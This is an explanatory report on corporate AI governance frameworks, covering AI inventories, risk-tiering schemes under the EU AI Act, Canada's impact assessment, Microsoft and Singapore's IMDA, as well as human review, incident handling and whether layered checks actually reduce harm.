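# Corporate AI governance frameworks: how risk tiers, human review and escalation channels work, and whether they catch unsafe systems

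## What a corporate AI governance framework contains

A corporate AI governance framework is the set of policies, roles, records and checks that a company relies on to decide which uses of AI to allow and how to supervise them. Most frameworks have a register of AI uses, a scheme that sorts those uses by risk, a way for people to check the systems' output, and a channel for staff to report problems. Banks had similar frameworks for their statistical models long before the current wave of AI, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. Companies that develop AI also have these frameworks, but most companies that need one are deployers, meaning they use a system that another firm, the provider, built or supplied.

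### One use case from proposal to retirement

A hypothetical online retailer wants a chatbot that answers complaints and can grant refunds of up to £50 without human approval. Most of the steps below follow IBM Promontory's *AI Governance and Risk Management*, a March 2026 guide for banks. IBM Promontory sells this kind of advice, so the guide describes a well-funded ideal, and a retailer's version would usually be simpler.

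The framework assesses each use case, which is one AI system applied to one task for one group of people. IBM Promontory prefers this to assessing the model itself because the same language model poses a small risk when it summarises internal documents and a large one when it helps decide who gets a loan. If the retailer's marketing team uses the chatbot's underlying model to draft emails, that use case gets its own entry.

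**Registration.** The head of customer service proposes the chatbot and becomes its business owner, the named manager who answers for it. She fills in an intake form that gives the purpose, the supplier, the sensitivity of the data, a provisional risk tier and the first few measurements to watch. The form becomes an entry in the AI inventory, the company's register of use cases. The controls that can stop her at this stage are mostly software. IBM Promontory recommends that release systems block any AI without an inventory entry, and that automatic scans search the company's code and cloud accounts for undeclared AI. A company without those blocks relies on people to register their tools voluntarily, and some will use a tool without registering it. Practitioners call this shadow AI.

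The owner proposes a risk tier, risk staff confirm or change it, and a committee settles disputes. The tier determines which checks come next, so how the company scores risk matters a great deal. A chatbot that talks to customers and moves money would probably be placed in a middle or higher tier. The company records the tier and the reasons for it. It can end the project at this point if its policy bans the use outright.

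**Tests.** The developers test first, and then people who did not build the chatbot validate it. IBM Promontory's checklist covers whether the design makes sense, whether the reference material (here, the refund policy) is fit for the job, how often the system states falsehoods, whether it treats groups of people differently, and whether a hostile user can manipulate it. To check for manipulation, a tester might paste in a fake manager's order to refund £500. The validators write a report, and in the middle tier and above, the chatbot cannot go live without their signature. Automated tests can fail a system, but IBM Promontory does not accept an automated pass as sufficient for approval.

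**Approval.** A review committee reads the report and either refuses the chatbot or approves it, sometimes with conditions, which might include the £50 limit. The committee records its decision in its minutes. If it approves the chatbot, engineers release it to a small share of customers before opening it to everyone.

**Human review.** Refunds above £50 wait for a member of staff to approve them, which is called human-in-the-loop review. Below £50, the chatbot acts alone and staff check a sample afterwards. IBM Promontory wants each tier to have written rules on how staff draw the sample, what a reviewer may decide, and who helps when cases pile up. The log stores the reviewer's decision with the customer's message, the chatbot's answer and the model version. A reviewer can stop a single refund, but many things go wrong if nobody has settled whether she can also stop the chatbot. *Keeping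 an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework for human oversight by researchers in computer science, psychology and law, warns of arrangements that make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it.

**Monitoring.** The owner and the technical staff track the rates of false statements, attempts at manipulation, answers that reviewers reject, and complaints. When a rate crosses a threshold, an alert goes to a named person, and engineers can restore the previous version within minutes if they have prepared for it. One weakness is that the supplier may update the model without telling the retailer, so that the validators' report no longer describes the system in use. IBM Promontory recommends contracts that require suppliers to announce changes, and a new validation after any material change.

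**Incident handling.** One weekend a trick for extracting refunds spreads online, and the chatbot pays out 4,000 times. An on-call engineer switches off the refund function. Risk staff open an incident file containing a frozen copy of the logs, measurements from the time of the incident, the original validation report, an analysis of the cause and a repair plan. The problem reaches the committee through an escalation channel (a defined route to someone with authority to act), and the committee decides whether to restore the function. IBM Promontory calls for the company to record near misses in the same way.

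**Retirement.** When the retailer replaces the chatbot, the owner closes its inventory entry, and engineers archive its logs and remove its access to payments and customer data. IBM Promontory includes exit plans for suppliers but no separate retirement step. This omission matters more for a chatbot that can pay people than for a spreadsheet model, because a forgotten chatbot with payment access could still send money.

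The order in which a company builds these parts also matters. IBM Promontory's timetable puts the intake form and register in the first 30 days, validation and logging by day 90, and the tested off-switch and incident playbook by day 180. A bank that followed it could have a good list of its AI systems months before it had tested a way to turn one off.

### Who does what

Companies usually divide these jobs among "three lines", a model that the Institute of Internal Auditors did much to spread. The first line is the business owner and the developers, who take the risk and gain from it. The second is risk and compliance staff, who set the rules, validate systems and challenge the first line's judgements. The third is internal auditors, who later check whether the other two lines did what the policy requires and report to the board or its audit committee. The auditors don't build or approve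 the chatbot.

The refund case shows the reason for the split. The head of customer service wants the chatbot live before Christmas, and her bonus may depend on it, so somebody else should decide whether the tests were good enough.

The board sits above the lines. In IBM Promontory's design, it approves the framework and the risk appetite (how much and what kind of risk the company will accept), then receives periodic reports on incidents and the more serious use cases. The review committee, not the board, looks at individual chatbots. IBM Promontory calls this committee an AI council, and its members come from model risk, compliance, information security, the business divisions and a central AI team. The central team runs the intake form and supplies templates and training. Some firms also appoint a chief AI officer.

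In practice, the three lines are less separate than they look in the diagram. The second line mostly learns about a system from documents that the first line wrote. The heads of business divisions sit on the council that rules on disputes over their own projects' tiers. An audit may not happen until a year after launch. In a firm of sixty people, one manager may fill all three lines by proposing, assessing and checking the same tool.

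### Where the parts come from

The inventory and the independent validator come from bank supervision. In April 2011 the US Federal Reserve issued SR 11-7, a letter on "model risk", the losses a bank can suffer when it relies on a wrong model or misuses a sound one. The Federal Reserve told banks to keep an inventory of their models, including recently retired ones, and to have people other than the developers validate them. It also called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from informed people with the incentive, competence and influence to get models changed. The compliance vendor RiskTemplate (2026) describes the letter as the de facto standard for insurers, asset managers and financial technology firms as well, because it was the most concrete document available.

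On 17 April 2026 the three federal bank regulators replaced SR 11-7 with looser guidance, which the Federal Reserve published as SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The regulators expect it to matter mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they let each bank fit its practices to its own risks. One of the three, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said the guidance sets no enforceable standards and that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism" (quoted in RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous*, 2026).

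It also leaves out the systems that most companies now worry about. According to *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*, a summary by the consultancy Patomak, the guidance covers other AI models but expressly excludes generative AI, which produces text or images, and agentic AI, which plans and carries out steps itself. The guidance therefore wouldn't cover the refund chatbot if a bank ran it. Many corporate policies are still based on the old letter, SR 11-7. A month before the regulators withdrew it, IBM Promontory's guide listed it among the rules for banks to consider.

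Much of the rest comes from two voluntary documents. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. It groups the work under four headings: govern (set policy and roles), map (understand the use and its context), measure (test and track the risks) and manage (act on them). ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard published in December 2023, covers the management system around AI, including a written policy, risk and impact assessments, internal audits and regular review by senior management. An outside body can certify a company against ISO/IEC 42001. Certification confirms that the company runs such a system, but not that any particular chatbot is safe. A customer can make either document binding on a company by writing it into their contract.

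### Which legal duties apply now

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 makes several of these practices law, chiefly for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 9 requires providers of these systems to run a risk management process throughout the system's life, in which they identify foreseeable risks, reduce them and test the result. Article 14 requires providers to design the system so that people can oversee it, which includes being able to override its output, stop it, and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. Article 26 requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it, monitor the system and keep its logs.

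None of those three articles applies yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but nine days earlier the EU published *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law that postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The Act's general start date did not change (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline 2026*, 2026), so the Act is now partly in force.

| Duty under the AI Act | Who bears it | Start date |
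|---|---|---|
| Support staff's AI literacy (Art. 4) | Providers and deployers | 2 February 2025, with softer wording since 27 July 2026 |
| Make clear to people that they are dealing with an AI system (Art. 50) | Providers | 2 August 2026 |
| Risk management (Art. 9) and design for human oversight (Art. 14) | Providers of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring; 2 August 2028 for AI in products under Annex I, such as medical devices |
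| Competent oversight, monitoring and logs (Art. 26) | Deployers of high-risk systems | The same two dates |

Article 4 of the EU AI Act now requires companies to take measures to support the development of AI literacy among their staff, where it once required them to ensure a sufficient level of it. The European Union states that companies need not guarantee any specific level in any individual. The softer wording matters because training is the cheapest part of a framework and the easiest to show an inspector.

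The amending law also exempts high-risk systems from the duties if they enter service before the relevant start date, unless their design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must still comply by August 2030. A private employer that installs a CV-sorting tool in November 2027 and does not significantly change its design could use it for years without having any duties under Article 26.

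Refunds are not on the Annex III list, so Articles 9, 14 and 26 would not apply to the refund chatbot even in 2028. Its provider has to make sure customers know they are talking to a machine, the retailer has to take some steps to improve staff AI literacy, and ordinary consumer and data protection law still applies. Nearly everything in the walk-through above, from the inventory entry to the off-switch, is voluntary.

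### How many companies check what AI produces

The best figures on how far companies have made that choice come from two British government surveys. The first, *AI Adoption Research* (2026) from DSIT, the UK's science and technology department, is based on 3,500 telephone interviews in early 2025 with private businesses of five or more employees. It found that 16% of them used AI. Of those users, 84% reported at least some human input or checking of the AI's output, 67% reported significant checking, and 2% reported none.

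For the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026), interviewers repeated the exercise with 3,503 businesses between January and April 2026 and held 50 longer follow-up conversations. *Adoption doubled. Governance didn't* (Saxton, 2026) reports from this research that AI use had doubled to 32% of businesses and that 81% of users reported at least some checking. Under 1% of large businesses reported no checking, compared with 8% of medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees).

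The drop from 84% to 81% is weak evidence of a decline in checking, although Saxton, who publishes his own list of AI controls, reads it that way. The 2025 survey reached about 645 businesses that had adopted AI, so its margin of error is nearly three points in either direction, and the 2026 survey adds its own. The doubling of adoption is a firmer result, and it means more businesses use AI without reporting any checking even if habits stayed the same. Based on the adoption and checking figures, their share of all businesses rose from about 2.6% to about 6%.

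Businesses are less likely to have written rules for AI than to check its output. Most of those in the longer interviews had no documented policy, and the researchers called responsible use "typically informal and evolving". Fifty interviews are too few to give a national percentage, but they suggest that British businesses usually rely on an employee to read the output before sending it, with no inventory, risk tiers or committee. Saxton guesses that in medium-sized firms, several teams use AI before anyone has the authority to oversee it. This is plausible, but the survey did not test it.

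Another reason to treat 81% as a ceiling is that the interviewers asked for the person in charge of technology, who cannot report whether colleagues check AI tools that he or she doesn't know they use. DSIT acknowledges that its method gives no insight into this "shadow AI".

### Three meanings of "works"

A company that says its framework works may mean that people follow the procedure, that the checks catch errors, or that less harm occurs. Suppose 1,000 of the refund chatbot's refunds above £50 wait for approval in a month, and 40 of them are wrong. If all 1,000 carry a reviewer's name and a time, the reviewers followed the procedure fully, and an auditor would find no fault. But if they stopped only 10 of the 40, their detection rate, the share of real errors caught, was 25%. They may also have rejected some correct refunds, and the share of correct cases rejected is the false alarm rate.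 Both rates are needed to judge the reviewers, because rejecting every refund would catch all 40 errors but also block all 960 correct refunds.

The number of errors reviewers catch doesn't show how much harm they prevent. The chatbot's most costly mistakes may have been refunds it wrongly refused. Those customers gave up, and the refusals never entered the review queue. Reviewers could then catch all 40 bad approvals and still leave most of the damage untouched. Losses may also fall because the supplier shipped a better model, even while reviewers approve everything they see.

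Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. They treat detecting errors as one means to that end. Another is handover, in which a person takes control when the system reaches its limits. The most demanding is what they call synergy, in which people overrule the AI when it is wrong and leave it alone when it is right, so that the pair does better than either would alone.

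Each meaning needs its own kind of evidence. Records can show whether staff followed the procedure. Measuring detection requires knowing where the errors are, which in practice means planting some or carefully rechecking a sample. Evidence on harm requires comparing a company with similar ones, or with itself before it had the framework. Surveys such as EY's, which ask firms about both their controls and their losses, provide only some of this evidence. The British figure of 81% is evidence about procedure, since it is the share of AI-using businesses whose technology manager told an interviewer that somebody checks.

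## How AI uses are listed and sorted into risk tiers

A company can only assess the AI uses it knows about, so a framework starts with the AI inventory. A use missing from the inventory gets no risk tier, and none of the later checks apply to it.

### How a company fills its inventory

Companies have four main ways to find their AI uses. One is the intake form, like the one the head of customer service filled in for the refund chatbot. It gives the fullest account of a use because the person who wants the system explains its purpose. But it only works if that person knows the tool counts as AI and is willing to wait for approval.

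Procurement staff can find undeclared tools by asking suppliers, before signing or renewing a contract, whether the product contains AI and whose model it runs on. IBM Promontory advises banks to rank their suppliers by importance and to require the critical ones to provide a "model card", a short document on what a model does and where it fails. Procurement checks miss free tools, as well as AI that a supplier adds to existing software, such as a chatbot included in a routine update to a payroll package.

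IBM Promontory recommends automatic scans, which can look for models, prompts and agent workflows and send an alert about anything missing from the inventory. A company can also scan its network traffic for connections to known AI services. This might show that 40 people in the accounts department use an outside chatbot, but not whether they are editing emails or deciding which invoices to pay. It would also miss a chatbot on an employee's own phone.

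The last method is to ask staff which AI tools they use and what for. Their answers can include tools they use on personal phones or through free accounts. But what staff report also depends on what they expect to happen next. If managers ban every tool that staff declare, staff will probably declare fewer in the next survey.

### What an inventory entry records

After finding an AI use, the company maps it, which means writing down its purpose, the people it affects, the data it handles, how much it does without human involvement, and the supplier's model it runs on. The table gives two invented entries for the online retailer.

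| | Refund chatbot | CV-sorting tool |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Answer complaints and grant refunds | Rank applicants for warehouse jobs |
| People affected | Customers who complain | Job applicants |
| Data | Messages, orders and payment details | Work history and education |
| Autonomy | Pays up to £50 without approval | Ranks people; a recruiter chooses whom to interview |
| Supplier's model | A general language model | A recruitment firm's product, built on the same language model |

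The row for people affected is easy to get wrong. The owner of the CV tool may think of the recruiters who use it and forget the applicants, who have more to lose. The last row matters when something changes at the supplier. The retailer bought its two tools from different firms, so its staff may not realise that one faulty model update could affect both. IBM Promontory recommends a live map of which systems depend on which models, data sources and suppliers.

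The company also has to decide how much each entry covers. An entry called "customer service AI" could include a tool that gives out opening hours and one that pays refunds, and a reviewer who thinks mainly of the opening hours will underrate the risk. But a separate entry for every type of question would create more entries than the risk staff could handle. One workable rule is to start a new entry whenever there is a change in the purpose, the people affected or the actions the system can take.

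### Lists of named uses

The simplest way to assign a tier is to look the use up in a list. The EU AI Act does this for its high-risk class, whose main duties start in December 2027. Article 6 puts two kinds of AI in the class. The first is AI that is a product, or a safety component of a product, regulated under the laws listed in Annex I, if that product must already pass an outside safety assessment. The second is AI for the uses named in Annex III, which fall into eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement, migration and border control, and justice and elections.

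The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain how to read the list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. The Commission treats the list as exhaustive, so a use that falls within one of the eight areas but matches no named use is not high-risk under Annex III. For example, the list includes software that scores a person's creditworthiness but not software that scores a company from its balance sheet.

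A system's risk tier depends on its intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. Adding a human reviewer does not change that purpose, so the retailer's CV-sorting tool would be high-risk even if a recruiter read every CV.

A provider can exempt a system on the Annex III list if it does one of four limited jobs:

- a narrow procedural task
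- improving work that a person has already finished
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing human judgement
- preparing for an assessment that somebody else will make

The European Commission's examples show how narrow these exemptions are. Software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for is exempt because the task is procedural, but software that labels documents "useful" or "less useful" isn't, because those labels are value judgements. A tool that shows a benefits officer the relevant law is exempt as preparation for an assessment, but not if it recommends a decision on the case.

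A system cannot be exempt if it profiles people, which means using personal data to evaluate things like their health, reliability or performance at work. The CV-sorting tool would not qualify, since it ranks applicants by their work history. The rule can also apply to tools that look harmless, such as one the Commission describes that checks whether hiring decisions depart from a company's past pattern. That tool could be exempt if it did not also evaluate the recruiters' personal characteristics.

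The provider decides whether an exemption applies. It must record its reasons and register the system in an EU database, a duty that negotiators restored in their 2026 deal on amending the Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. National authorities can overrule the provider, and can fine it if it misclassified the system to avoid the rules. The Commission encourages companies to check the database before buying a system, which gives procurement staff another source for the inventory.

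A list is quick to use, and two companies with the same CV tool should reach the same answer. But it only covers harms that lawmakers thought of and chose to include. The European Commission can add uses, and the Act provides for a yearly review of the list. Even so, a company that tiered its systems by Annex III alone would put the refund chatbot in the same class as a spell-checker.

### Scored questionnaires

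A questionnaire can assess uses that nobody has listed. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* is a mandatory questionnaire for federal departments that automate administrative decisions. It has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation (what the department does to reduce the risk), worth up to 77.

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Share of total |
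|---|---|---|---|
| Project (reasons for automating, groups served) | 10 | 22 | 13% |
| System (capabilities, who built it) | 9 | 17 | 10% |
| Algorithm (whether it can be explained, whether it keeps learning) | 9 | 15 | 9% |
| Decision (what kind of decision it makes or supports) | 1 | 8 | 5% |
| Impact (rights, health, income, reversibility) | 20 | 52 | 31% |
| Data (personal information, quality, security) | 16 | 55 | 33% |

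The department's score as a percentage of the maximum determines the impact level. Up to 25% is Level I (little or no impact), up to 50% is Level II (moderate), up to 75% is Level III (high), and anything higher is Level IV (very high).

A department gets a 15% deduction from its risk score only if it earns at least 80% of the available mitigation points. Suppose a project has 95 risk points, which is 56% of the maximum and puts it in Level III. The department needs at least 62 mitigation points to lower the score to about 81, or 48% of the maximum, and move the project to Level II; with 61, the project stays in Level III.

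The total score can understate a severe effect on people if the data and the technology are simple. Questions about data carry slightly more points than questions about the effect on people. A project with the maximum score for its effect on people and no points in any other area would reach 31%, which is only Level II, though a real project would pick up some points elsewhere.

The most doubtful rule is the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's instruction that departments choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. A team that never investigated a risk can therefore score lower than a team that investigated and found a problem. The Secretariat partly makes up for this by requiring departments to repeat the assessment before the system goes live, publish the final result, and update it on a schedule. Publication lets outsiders challenge a convenient answer, which they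 usually can't do with a private company's internal questionnaire.

The questionnaire has also changed with the technology. An older version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 51 risk questions worth 126 points. Questions about the system and the algorithm made up 6 of those points, or 5%. They now make up 32 points, or 19% of the total.

The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a tool that helps manage the employment insurance workload report a score of 30 points, which put the tool in Level I. At that low level, the department did not have to get a peer review or give notice.

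### How Microsoft and banks decide what is high-risk

Microsoft combines a short questionnaire with a few broad triggers. According to its *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2026), employees answer a few factual questions about a generative AI product, and software then directs them to the requirements that apply. Factual questions leave less room for optimism than ratings do, because it is easier to answer honestly whether a product handles health records than to rate its riskiness from 1 to 5.

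A product also goes to a Sensitive Use review if its foreseeable use or misuse could affect a person's legal status or life opportunities, cause significant physical or psychological injury, or restrict human rights. This test is broader than the EU's because it covers misuse, which the AI Act's definition of intended purpose leaves out. Microsoft bars outright some other uses, which it calls Restricted Uses. When its staff want to deploy another company's AI application, they check it against both categories and record its intended uses and known limitations in an internal registry.

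Microsoft's reviewers handled more than 450 Sensitive Use cases between July 2025 and June 2026, nearly a quarter of the about 1,900 submitted since 2019. More than 30% of the recent cases involved agents or similar autonomous features, and nearly 30% were custom systems for customers. Over the same 12 months, almost 2,500 generative AI products and features went through pre-release review. These figures don't show how often a review changed or stopped a product.

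Banks usually sort their systems by materiality, meaning how much harm a failure could do. IBM Promontory tells them to concentrate on uses that could cause serious financial, regulatory or reputational harm, which is mostly harm to the bank. Canada's questionnaire puts more weight on harm to the person. The two approaches often produce similar ratings, because a bank that treats borrowers unfairly risks a penalty. But if a lending model wrongly refuses 300 good applicants, the bank loses a little profit while some applicants lose the chance to buy a home. A bank that sorts only by materiality may keep that model in a low tier until a regulator or a journalist notices the wrongful refusals.

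### How the scoring rule can decide the tier

An invented example shows how much a risk tier can depend on the way scores are combined. A manufacturer scores each AI use from 1 to 5 on four factors: the severity of the worst plausible harm, the number of people affected, the system's autonomy and the amount of personal data. An average below 2.5 means low risk. Its engineers want a tool that reads sensor data at one chemical plant and advises them which valves to service now and which can wait.

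Bad advice could lead to a toxic leak, so the tool scores 5 for severity. It scores 2 for people affected because it covers a single site, 1 for autonomy because an engineer makes the decision, and 1 for personal data because it uses none. The average is 2.25, so the tool is rated low risk. If the company used the highest score instead, the tool would go into the top tier.

Averaging misclassifies this tool because low scores on unrelated factors offset its high score for severity. Not using personal data lowers the tool's average but doesn't make a valve less likely to leak. If the company dropped that factor, the tool would average 2.67 and no longer be low risk. A marketing tool that emails personal offers to millions of customers might score 1 for severity, 5 for people affected, 4 for autonomy and 4 for personal data. With an average of 3.5, it would get more scrutiny than the chemical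 plant tool.

Taking the highest score corrects the plant tool's tier, but it also puts lower-risk tools in the top tier. The marketing tool has a 5, so it joins the plant tool there even though its worst likely result is an unwanted email. If one use in ten scores 5 on any given factor, and the factors are independent, about 34% of uses end up in the top tier with four factors and 57% with eight. The more uses there are in the top tier, the less time validators have for the plant tool. The rule also misses risks that build up across factors, since a tool that scores 4 on everything ranks below one with a single 5. If a tool has only one 5, its owner can avoid the top tier by arguing that score down to 4.

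A better rule would base the minimum tier on severity. The manufacturer could put any use that scores 4 or 5 for severity in at least the middle tier, then use the other factors to decide whether it goes higher. The plant tool would then get independent checks, and the marketing tool would not reach the top tier just because it has a long mailing list. The manufacturer would still need someone outside the project to confirm the severity score.

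The autonomy score is also questionable. It is 1 only because the company assumes that an engineer will judge each piece of advice. If the engineers get used to following the list, the tool in effect decides which valves to service, even though its score is still 1.

The other schemes would also treat this tool differently from one another. Microsoft's injury trigger would probably cover it, since the company's example is a safety alert system in an industrial workplace. Annex III probably would not cover it, because the infrastructure uses that the European Commission names are digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, which do not include chemical plants. The tool could still be high-risk under Annex I if it were a safety component of a regulated product.

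### What each tier triggers

The tier determines how much work a system requires before and after release. The table shows what the manufacturer might require. The manufacturer is invented, but the independent sign-off for the middle tier and above and the regular attack tests for the top tier follow IBM Promontory's advice.

| Tier | Tests before release | Who signs | Human review in use | Reassessment |
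|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | The owner's own tests | Business owner | Occasional spot checks | Every two years |
| Middle | Validation by people who did not build the system | Independent validator | Regular samples, with approval of unusual cases | Every year |
| High | Validation plus simulated attacks and failures | Validator and review committee | A person approves each consequential action | Every six months |

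The averaging rule would let the maintenance manager at the chemical plant test the valve tool, sign off on it and run it for two years before anyone outside the department looked at it. The highest-score rule would require a validator, a committee decision and an engineer's approval of every change to the service schedule.

Some checks should apply in every tier, because a system may be placed in the wrong one. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires all departments to consult lawyers before they develop a system, to test it and monitor its results, and to give people a way to challenge decisions. The type of peer review and the extent of human involvement vary with the level. The Secretariat also suggests reassessing systems more often if they are in Levels III or IV, affect many people, or operate in surroundings that change quickly.

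A system can change the week after its annual review, so Canadian departments must also update the assessment whenever the system's functions or scope change. This rule works only if somebody notices the change, and a new use for an existing product is harder to notice than a new product.

### Why assistants and agents are hard to tier

General-purpose assistants are hard to classify by use case because they have no single use. Suppose the retailer buys a chat assistant for 2,000 office staff and enters it in the inventory as "drafting and summarising", in the low tier. One employee uses it to shorten emails. Another pastes in 80 CVs and asks for the best five. That is a new use case, which Annex III lists as high-risk, but the risk staff aren't alerted because the employee hasn't bought or installed anything.

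The European Commission would treat an assistant as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising promotes them. A deployer can also take on the provider's much heavier duties if it changes a system's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. This could happen to the retailer if its HR department made the assistant part of its hiring process.

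A company can give the assistant one general entry that lists permitted and forbidden uses, and require a separate entry for any use that affects decisions about people or money. This keeps the inventory to a manageable size, but it relies on 2,000 people recognizing when a use needs its own entry.

AI agents add a different problem because their risk depends on what they can do as well as what they are for. An agent that reads invoices and drafts payments has the same purpose whether or not it can send the money, but a mistake can do far more harm if it can. Microsoft makes a similar point about its own products, saying that an agent's risk varies with the tools it can reach, its permissions, what it remembers and how its actions build on one another. A one-off assessment therefore works less well for agents than for a single model with a fixed job.

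Splitting an agent into smaller parts doesn't solve this. One agent might extract details from CVs, a second score them and a third write the shortlist, and each task could look minor in its own inventory entry. The European Commission would assess the three as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, even if one would be exempt on its own.

The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), separates what an agent can do (its action-space) from how far it decides for itself how to reach a goal (its autonomy).

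An agent's action-space depends on which systems it can reach and what it may do in them. An agent in a sandbox, a sealed test area, can't affect anything outside it. An agent with access to the company's databases can do more damage, and one connected to outside services can do even more. At each of these levels, permission to write is riskier than permission to read, because an agent that can write can change or delete records. Agents that operate a computer through its screen and keyboard are especially hard to assess. They can do nearly anything a person could do at the same computer, so a list of their approved tools is a poor guide to what they can do.

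For autonomy, IMDA looks at how detailed the agent's instructions are and how closely people are involved. It describes four levels of involvement, from closest to loosest. At the first, a person approves every action. At the second, the agent needs approval before significant steps, such as any payment, and the person can take over at any time. At the third, it needs approval only at critical points, such as a payment above a set amount. At the fourth, it needs no approval, and staff may audit its actions later. The refund chatbot is at the third level because it needs approval only for refunds above £50.

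IMDA also considers whether someone can undo what the agent did. A draft email can be deleted, but a bank transfer to a fraudster may be unrecoverable, and a deleted database can be restored only from a backup. Mondaq's *Singapore's Agentic AI Framework*, a guide for companies entering that market, lists three further factors: access to sensitive data, the complexity of the task, and how much error the field can tolerate. In May 2026, after feedback from more than 60 companies, IMDA added the complexity of the whole system and the use of third-party products.

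A company could add these factors to its questionnaire, but it would have to decide how much human approval should lower a system's risk rating. Under IMDA's scheme, closer human involvement lowers the risk by reducing the system's autonomy, whereas under the EU's a listed use stays in the high-risk class regardless. IMDA's approach is more sensitive to how a system runs, and it gives companies a reason to keep people involved. The EU's is safer if the people who give approval tend to do so without much scrutiny, and IMDA itself warns that automation bias is a growing concern as agents become more capable.

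The new factors also affect when a company should reassess a system's tier. Suppose the retailer raises the refund chatbot's limit from £50 to £500 to shorten the approval queue. The purpose, customers, data and model stay the same, so a scheme based only on those would not change the tier. But the retailer can now lose up to ten times as much money on each bad refund, and an engineer can raise the limit by editing one number in a settings file.

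## Four views on whether these frameworks work

A company can register every AI use and assign each a sensible risk tier without knowing whether this prevents harm. Researchers, standards bodies, AI companies and campaigners disagree about whether it does, and most take one of four positions. Some think layered checks work if companies fund them properly. Others think human review mostly gives false assurance. AI developers have begun to argue that software should do the routine checking, while people handle plans, exceptions and high-stakes decisions. Some critics think the frameworks are largely for show and that companies override them when money is at stake.

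A person can hold more than one of these views. For example, the academics who make the best case for layered checks cite the main critics of human review and accept much of their criticism.

### Layered checks work if companies pay for them

People who defend these frameworks argue for several layers of checks, without claiming that any single check is reliable. Gaube and colleagues developed their framework at a 2025 seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre. They treat human oversight as one layer of risk management, because it "cannot address all risks", and divide oversight itself into at least three layers. In real time, somebody corrects or blocks individual outputs. At the systemic level, staff look for patterns over days or weeks, then redesign or retrain the system. At the compliance level, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties.

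People in different layers see different things. A reviewer who handles the retailer's refunds one at a time might judge each one correctly but never learn that the chatbot refuses twice as many requests from customers who write in broken English. An analyst with three weeks of logs could find the pattern in an afternoon.

Standards bodies and corporate responsible-AI offices, such as Microsoft's, reason in much the same way. NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001 both divide the work into several steps, so a later step may catch a problem that an earlier one missed. ISO/IEC 42001 also requires a company to provide the resources its management system needs.

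How much extra checks help depends on whether they miss the same errors. Suppose a company runs three checks and each misses 30% of errors. If the misses are independent, an error that gets past one check is no more likely than any other to get past the next, so 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%, of errors get past all three. If all three miss the same errors, 30% get through, and the second and third checks catch nothing the first one missed.

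Real checks probably fall in between, because some errors are hard for everyone to spot. For example, all three checkers might rely on the same out-of-date refund policy. Let *s* be the share of errors that no check can catch, and assume the checks miss the other errors independently. Each check misses 30% of errors overall, so it misses (0.3 − *s*)/(1 − *s*) of the others. The share that gets past all three is *s* + (1 − *s*) × [(0.3 − *s*)/(1 − *s*)]³.

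| How the misses overlap | Errors that get past all three checks, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| No two checks miss the same error | 0 |
| The misses are independent | 27 |
| Every check misses the same 100, and the other misses are independent | 110 |
| Every check misses the same 200, and the other misses are independent | 202 |
| All three checks miss the same 300 | 300 |

Even a small overlap in what the checks miss lets many more errors through. When all three checks miss the same 10% of errors, 11% get through, about four times as many as with independent checks. A fourth check of the same kind would only reduce this to 10.2%. Replacing the third check with one that also misses 30%, but independently of the other two, would reduce the 11% to 4.3%. A company with money for one more check should therefore look for a different kind. A complaints line for refused customers would probably catch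 more of the remaining errors than another manager reading the same summary.

The calculation also assumes that people check just as carefully when they know somebody else will check too. Gaube and colleagues tried their planning template on a hiring system and found that responsibility could become unclear between its two official overseers. If three reviewers each become less careful and miss 67% of errors instead of 30%, about 30% of errors get past all three even when their misses are independent, which is the same share that one careful reviewer would miss.

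This view therefore depends heavily on its condition about resources. Gaube and colleagues turn that condition into questions a company can ask about any overseer. Does she have the right information, can she notice signs of trouble in it, and does she interpret them correctly? Does she have the authority, skill and willingness to act, and is there an action she can take in time? A recruiter who sees only the CV tool's top ten candidates fails the first test because she has no information about the people it rejected.

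Careful review may not save enough money to justify its cost. Reviewing 1,000 refunds a month takes about 33 hours at two minutes each and 167 hours, roughly one full-time job, at ten minutes each. Suppose the slower review raises the detection rate from 25% to 75%, so that reviewers stop 30 of the 40 wrong refunds instead of 10. If a wrong refund costs £100 and an hour of review costs £15, the retailer spends £2,000 more and saves £2,000, so it has no financial reason to choose the slower review. It would have even less reason if the errors were wrongful refusals, because the customers would bear the loss.

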